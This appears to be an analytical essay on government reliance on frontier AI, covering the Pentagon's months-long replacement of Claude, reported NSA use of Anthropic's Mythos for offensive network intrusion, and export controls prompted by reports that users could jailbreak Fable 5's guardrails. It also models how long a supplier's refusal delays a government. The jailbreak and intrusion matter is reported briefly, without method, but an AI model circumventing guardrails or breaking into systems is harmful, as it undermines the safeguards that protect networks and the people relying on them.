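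The two situations differ in both the model and the tools, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. That would take two more measurements, one of Claude without agents or email access and one of ChatGPT with them. The official probably also chose tasks that suit the home computer, and people's estimates of their own time are rough. But the explanation is credible because the official could have made the simpler complaint that the Pentagon had dropped the best model, but didn't. Buying Claude again would do little for someone who still had to copy text by hand between an inbox and a chat window.

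### Why the Pentagon took longer than State

The State Department replaced Claude within a week, accepting a ten-point drop in general capability. The Pentagon took the longest, more than seven months, although it lost the least general capability. OpenAI's and Google's best models already matched Anthropic's on that measure, and the newer ones the Pentagon eventually installed were better still.

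Most of the reasons Pentagon staff and contractors gave for how long the removal took were not about the model itself. Classified networks need approved hardware and certified software. People had built workflows around Claude's habits and had to rebuild and test them. One contractor complained that operators had only just become comfortable with AI. Some managers waited for a political settlement, which was not unreasonable, since Trump met Amodei twice at the White House shortly before the Pentagon's October statement and called him "great". Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the length of the removal showed that "these things are not just plug and play".

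If Michael's 90% is right, the forecast of 12 to 18 months for certification was too long for most of the work. The Pentagon may have shortened its procedures, or the estimate may have applied only to the most demanding systems. Saunders's company works for the military and had no obvious reason to understate the job. OpenAI also announced its own deal for the classified network on the evening of the ban, so part of the preparation began at once.

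Capability explains some of the reluctance. A former senior defence official told the BBC that "there was concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when Hegseth gave the order. Claude may also have been stronger on military tasks than the index suggests, and staff who use a model every day notice things that benchmarks don't measure. But if Claude had been far ahead on the Pentagon's work, the department would have struggled to reach 90%. The evidence is consistent with Claude being slightly more capable and very difficult to move away from.

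### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Pentagon that collects foreign signals intelligence and attacks foreign networks. In April, it was using Anthropic's new Mythos Preview even though the phase-out was under way, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One of them said that use was spreading within the Pentagon. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them.

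The phase-out still had months to run, so the NSA was not necessarily breaking the order. But it was taking up a new model from a supplier that the department was removing, which went beyond finishing old projects on Claude. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in the same month that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security.

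The NSA's use of Mythos is less certain. Most organisations with access searched their own systems for flaws, but according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. It also reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to guide the model's use and adapt it. One person close to the arrangement said Mythos would help get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the agency had used it in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment.

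The evidence that the NSA had access to Mythos is stronger than the evidence about what the access was for. Several outlets reported the access from their own sources, and later reports that analysts had lost Mythos imply that they once had it. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had reported that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of the classified systems. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives both accounts. Even an authorised exercise would show that the model was good at breaking into systems.

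Anthropic had a clear lead on this task, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was markedly worse than Mythos Preview at building working attacks. The government accepted a ten-point drop in StateChat, but it allowed the use of an Anthropic model where Anthropic was clearly ahead. Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos's ability to find and patch flaws made it "a separate national security moment", which the government was handling as a whole. The embedded engineers may also help explain the decision, since they gave the NSA something that a customer of another company would have had to build from nothing.

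Agencies outside the Pentagon wanted Mythos but had trouble getting it, for reasons that had little to do with the Pentagon's dispute. Their technology leaders lacked clear White House direction on how to access and use it, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more companies, partly over security and partly because officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors (The Decoder, *White House worried about compute limits*).

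### Who took Mythos away

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, the newer version, because of an order from their own government. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails that Anthropic had just released to the public. The controls applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and they led the company to switch off both models, its two most advanced, for everyone.

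Officials gave several reasons. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and about 50 more then got it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post attributed this account to two anonymous White House officials, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the South Korean company's name. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

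The immediate cause of the limits was a warning from Amazon that users could jailbreak Fable 5, that is, get around its guardrails. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Amodei had downplayed the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar ones. Sacks also denied that the limits were connected to the Pentagon dispute. Most of these details come from the opposing sides, so the safest conclusion is only that Commerce imposed the limits and that Anthropic had not refused the NSA anything.

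Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had pushed for the controls, according to the Post's White House sources, so the NSA apparently contributed to its own loss of access. Its red teams, which attack the agency's networks to test them, lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners. Other parts of the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements, Defense One reports.

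The loss was short. On 26 June Commerce allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the approved group included government agencies as well as large American companies. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic said it planned to start restoring access the next day (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to give its coming GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners, so an agency looking for a substitute would have needed Washington's permission to use that model too.

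Nobody has said publicly whether the October statement that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" also covers the NSA. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same sentence for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, without listing the agencies it covered.

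## When a refusal stops a government, and for how long

A company's refusal stops a government from using AI for a task when the company's model is good enough for that task and the best substitute is not. Suppose an agency will run a search programme only if it finds at least 90% of the relevant files. The refusal stops the programme if the company's model can find that share and the best substitute can't.

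| Refused model finds | Best substitute finds | Effect of the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 92% | The agency switches and misses a few more files |
| 95% | 85% | The refusal binds, and the programme stops |
| 88% | 80% | None, because neither model is good enough |

As in the example of the million documents, the substitute's score should include any staff and software the agency can afford to add.

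When one company refuses, a government can turn to the next willing supplier, which may also offer a frontier model. A refusal can therefore fail to stop even a job that only frontier models can do. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and the best Google and OpenAI models all scored at least 155 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open-weight model scored 148. Anthropic could not have stopped a job that needed a score of 152 unless Google and OpenAI also refused.

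A supplier may sell for one use but not another. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, much like Anthropic's terms, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, OpenAI could replace Claude in the work Anthropic had allowed, but the Pentagon would need xAI or an open-weight model for the two disputed uses. Nolan had reported that OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes, so its limits may rule out little that isn't already illegal.

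### How long the replacement takes

Even a government that can replace the refused model loses time. The substitute may not be good enough yet, and the agency has to move its work over. These two delays can overlap. For example, an open-weight model might match the refused one after four to seven months, while the agency might need six months to replace the model and one more to swap a better one into the finished system.

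| What the agency does | Total time if the open-weight model is ready after 4 months | After 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys from another frontier company at once | 6 months | 6 months |
| Rebuilds on a weaker open-weight model at once, then swaps in the better one | 6 months | 8 months |
| Waits for the better open-weight model, then rebuilds | 10 months | 13 months |

Any replacement would take six months, and the capability gap adds at most two more for an agency that starts rebuilding at once. How long the work stops also depends on whether the agency can keep using the old model in the meantime. The Pentagon had a six-month phase-out, so in this example buying from another company would not have interrupted the work. Users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had no phase-out when Anthropic switched both off in June.

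The four to seven months are counted from the refused model's release, so a later refusal leaves a shorter wait. An agency also needs only a substitute that is good enough for the job, which may be less capable than the refused model. In February, the best open-weight model was seven points behind Opus 4.6, or about six months at the frontier's usual pace. The wait would have been less than three months for a job that needed a score of 151, and there would have been no wait for one that needed 148.

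Governments can shorten the changeover by preparing for it. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered national security agencies to speed up their purchases of the most advanced models from several vendors, and gave them 120 days to update their procurement rules. Anthropic had the only frontier model on the classified networks when it refused, but the next company to refuse probably won't be in that position.

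### When the bar keeps rising

On a contested task, the capability the agency needs keeps rising. Suppose it starts at the refused model's level and rises at a fraction f of the pace at which models improve. An open-weight model that starts L months behind closes the gap by 1 − f months each month, so it catches up after L / (1 − f) months.

| Pace of the bar | Starting lag of 4 months | Starting lag of 7 months |
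| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not move | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half as fast as the models | 8 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters as fast | 16 months | 28 months |
| As fast as the models | never | never |

A spy agency whose targets defend themselves with the newest closed models is close to the last row. If every frontier company refuses to supply it, the refusal works for as long as they all keep refusing. If the targets use open-weight models instead, the agency needs roughly the capability of those models and can keep pace without a frontier company.

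### Several ways round a refusal

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what happens when a developer withholds a dangerous AI model from the public. Withholding delays only those who have no other way to get an adequate substitute. Other ways include building a model, stealing one, using a foreign release, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Commey, too, defines adequacy task by task.

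The same mathematics applies to a government that a company has refused. Each route to a substitute has a rate, equal to one divided by its average wait in years, and the rates of independent routes add up. If the total rate is λ, the average wait for a substitute is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose an agency needs an average of three months to get a model from another frontier company, six months to get a good enough open-weight model, and two years to build its own.

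| Routes still open | Total rate per year | Average wait | Chance of no substitute after six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 6.5 | just under 2 months | 4% |
| Open-weight model or building one | 2.5 | about 5 months | 29% |
| Building one | 0.5 | 24 months | 78% |

If a second frontier company refuses, little changes as long as a third still sells. If they all refuse, the average wait more than doubles, and it grows to two years if the agency also can't use open-weight models.

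The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but a single decision, such as an industry-wide pledge or a government order, can close several of them. The formula also treats open-weight models as equally likely to arrive at any moment, when they arrive on a fairly regular schedule. The exact percentages therefore matter less than how much the wait grows when a route closes.

In Commey's model, actors who value access more, or are better at getting it, find substitutes sooner. A refusal would then delay a county police force or a small country longer than it would delay the NSA.

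### The argument that refusing achieves little

Dwarkesh Patel argues that individual companies' refusals can't prevent mass surveillance. Even if the three leading companies all refuse, he says, others will match their models within about a year, and with more suppliers to choose from, the government will more easily find one willing to help. His argument holds only if open-weight models keep catching up, governments are allowed to use them and able to run them, and the capability needed for mass surveillance stays roughly the same.

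**Open-weight models keep catching up.** Patel predicts that by late 2027, "or certainly by 2028", open-weight models will match the frontier of twelve months earlier. On most tests in 2026 they were four to ten months behind, so the prediction would hold even if the lag grew to twelve months.

The gap could well grow. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it has fluctuated and that nothing guarantees it will stay small. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers depend partly on American technology. In November the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic has also made distillation harder,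 for example by preventing users from editing conversation history. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two pressures together as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

Developers may also stop publishing open-weight models. In a discussion on Interconnects, a speaker called these models an "insurance policy" but warned that companies won't keep publishing them out of goodwill. If the lag between frontier and open-weight models doubled from six months to twelve, a joint refusal by the frontier companies would hold for about a year on a task whose required capability stays fixed.

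Governments may use open-weight models, but access to them depends on political decisions that Washington and Beijing can change. On 16 October China proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of its most advanced models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten.

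No Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold. The top-ten test could cover many more, because a model may qualify on a single measure, such as usage. The draft rules exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before they take effect. The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

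China already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, although the scope of this duty is unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the ministry says online access to certain AI services would stay outside the controls. But a government that relies on online access again depends on the provider.

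The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models outright, but Zhou reports that it restricts their use through procurement bans. In July, 179 founders and companies urged Washington to keep the models available to American developers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, Woodward and Rogoyski report. Whatever the two companies' reasons, tighter limits on open-weight models would also make their own refusals harder to get around.

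The US government can repeal its own procurement bans if it badly needs a Chinese model, and it can fund American ones. A smaller country can't overturn restrictions imposed by Washington or Beijing. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise such countries to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve, with enough computers of their own to run it. No later export rule can remove a stored copy. But the copy doesn't improve, which makes it a poor fallback for breaking into networks that keep getting safer, though it is still a good one for translation.

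**Governments can run open-weight models.** Commey's model includes a separate delay between getting an AI model's weights and being able to use them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country with little AI of its own tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to build the capacity to run open-weight models for sensitive government work.

The camera scheme described earlier would need 1.8 million chips. At the same assumed chip speed, reading every American's messages would take only about 1,250. A rich government can therefore run the text programme on its own computers, but it would probably need the big cloud companies for the video. Those companies could also refuse, which gives them some of the power that the model's maker has lost.

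The weakest part of Patel's argument is the assumption that the AI capability a government needs stays fixed, because whether it does depends on the use. Nothing forces an agency that sorts documents or links records to raise its standards, but in cyber operations the targets keep improving their defences. Patel's conclusion is therefore strong for the surveillance he has in mind, but weak for an agency that attacks well-protected networks.

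A court or legislature can also raise the bar. If a law required an agency to confirm 99% of its matches before acting on them, a model that had been good enough might no longer be.

### What a refusal can still limit

A refusal that doesn't stop a programme may still make it smaller. Suppose 100 officers each check five names an hour for 1,600 hours a year, or 800,000 names. If one in ten of the frontier model's suggestions is right, they find 80,000 people, but if only one in 40 of the substitute's is right, they find 20,000. The agency could make up the difference with 300 more officers, at about $24 million a year. A large department might pay that, but a city police force probably couldn't. This limit applies only if officers check the names before the agency acts on them.

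A refusal can also delay a programme by months if engineers need a frontier model to build the software, even when the finished software runs without one. There is hardly any delay if another frontier company will write the code.

Patel also suggests that refusals could become more effective if companies such as Amazon come to build and maintain all their products with AI. A government that bans one AI company might then force its other suppliers to choose between its contracts and that company's AI. The Pentagon accounts for a tiny fraction of these suppliers' revenue, so some might drop the Pentagon. This hasn't happened so far. The Pentagon found willing replacements, and contractors could keep Claude for their other customers.

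### Have open-weight models already ended the company's hold?

Grogan thinks open-weight models perform about as well as closed ones on most tasks, and that a government that holds the weights can retrain them on classified data and run them on computers with no outside connection. On this view, no company's policy applies, and no vendor can cut off access by changing its API policy.

The argument fits the State Department, whose chatbot could have run about as well on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as on the model it chose. It fits the Pentagon less well, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 14 points below Opus 4.6. The Pentagon turned to closed models from other companies, and the NSA began using Mythos. Some agencies wanted the newest model, which a company can still withhold.

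The government has since tried to get the same security from closed models. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Fudan University reports that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. A company that accepts such terms can refuse a new contract or withhold its next model, but it can't withdraw a model it has already delivered.

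The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, so an agency could keep a company whose model it can't replace.

### Whether a delay is long enough

A temporary refusal can still matter if someone uses the time to set a lasting limit. Patel concludes that only laws and norms can keep a government from using AI for mass surveillance. Commey gives a formula for a similar race, in which defenders with early access to a model try to put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. With no deadline, the chance that protection comes first is μ / (μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which protection arrives and λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute.

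Suppose a law takes two years on average and a court order takes four months. With the rates from the earlier example, the chances are as follows.

| Routes open to the government | Law comes before the substitute | Court order comes before the substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another frontier company, an open-weight model or building one | 7% | 32% |
| Open-weight model or building one | 17% | 55% |
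| Building one | 50% | 86% |

If Anthropic refuses alone, Congress is very unlikely to act in time. If the frontier companies refuse together, a court would have a better than even chance of acting in time, and federal judges have already interrupted the government's citizenship checks. But a court needs a law to apply, and if Astral Codex Ten's guest writers are right, existing law forbids little of this surveillance.
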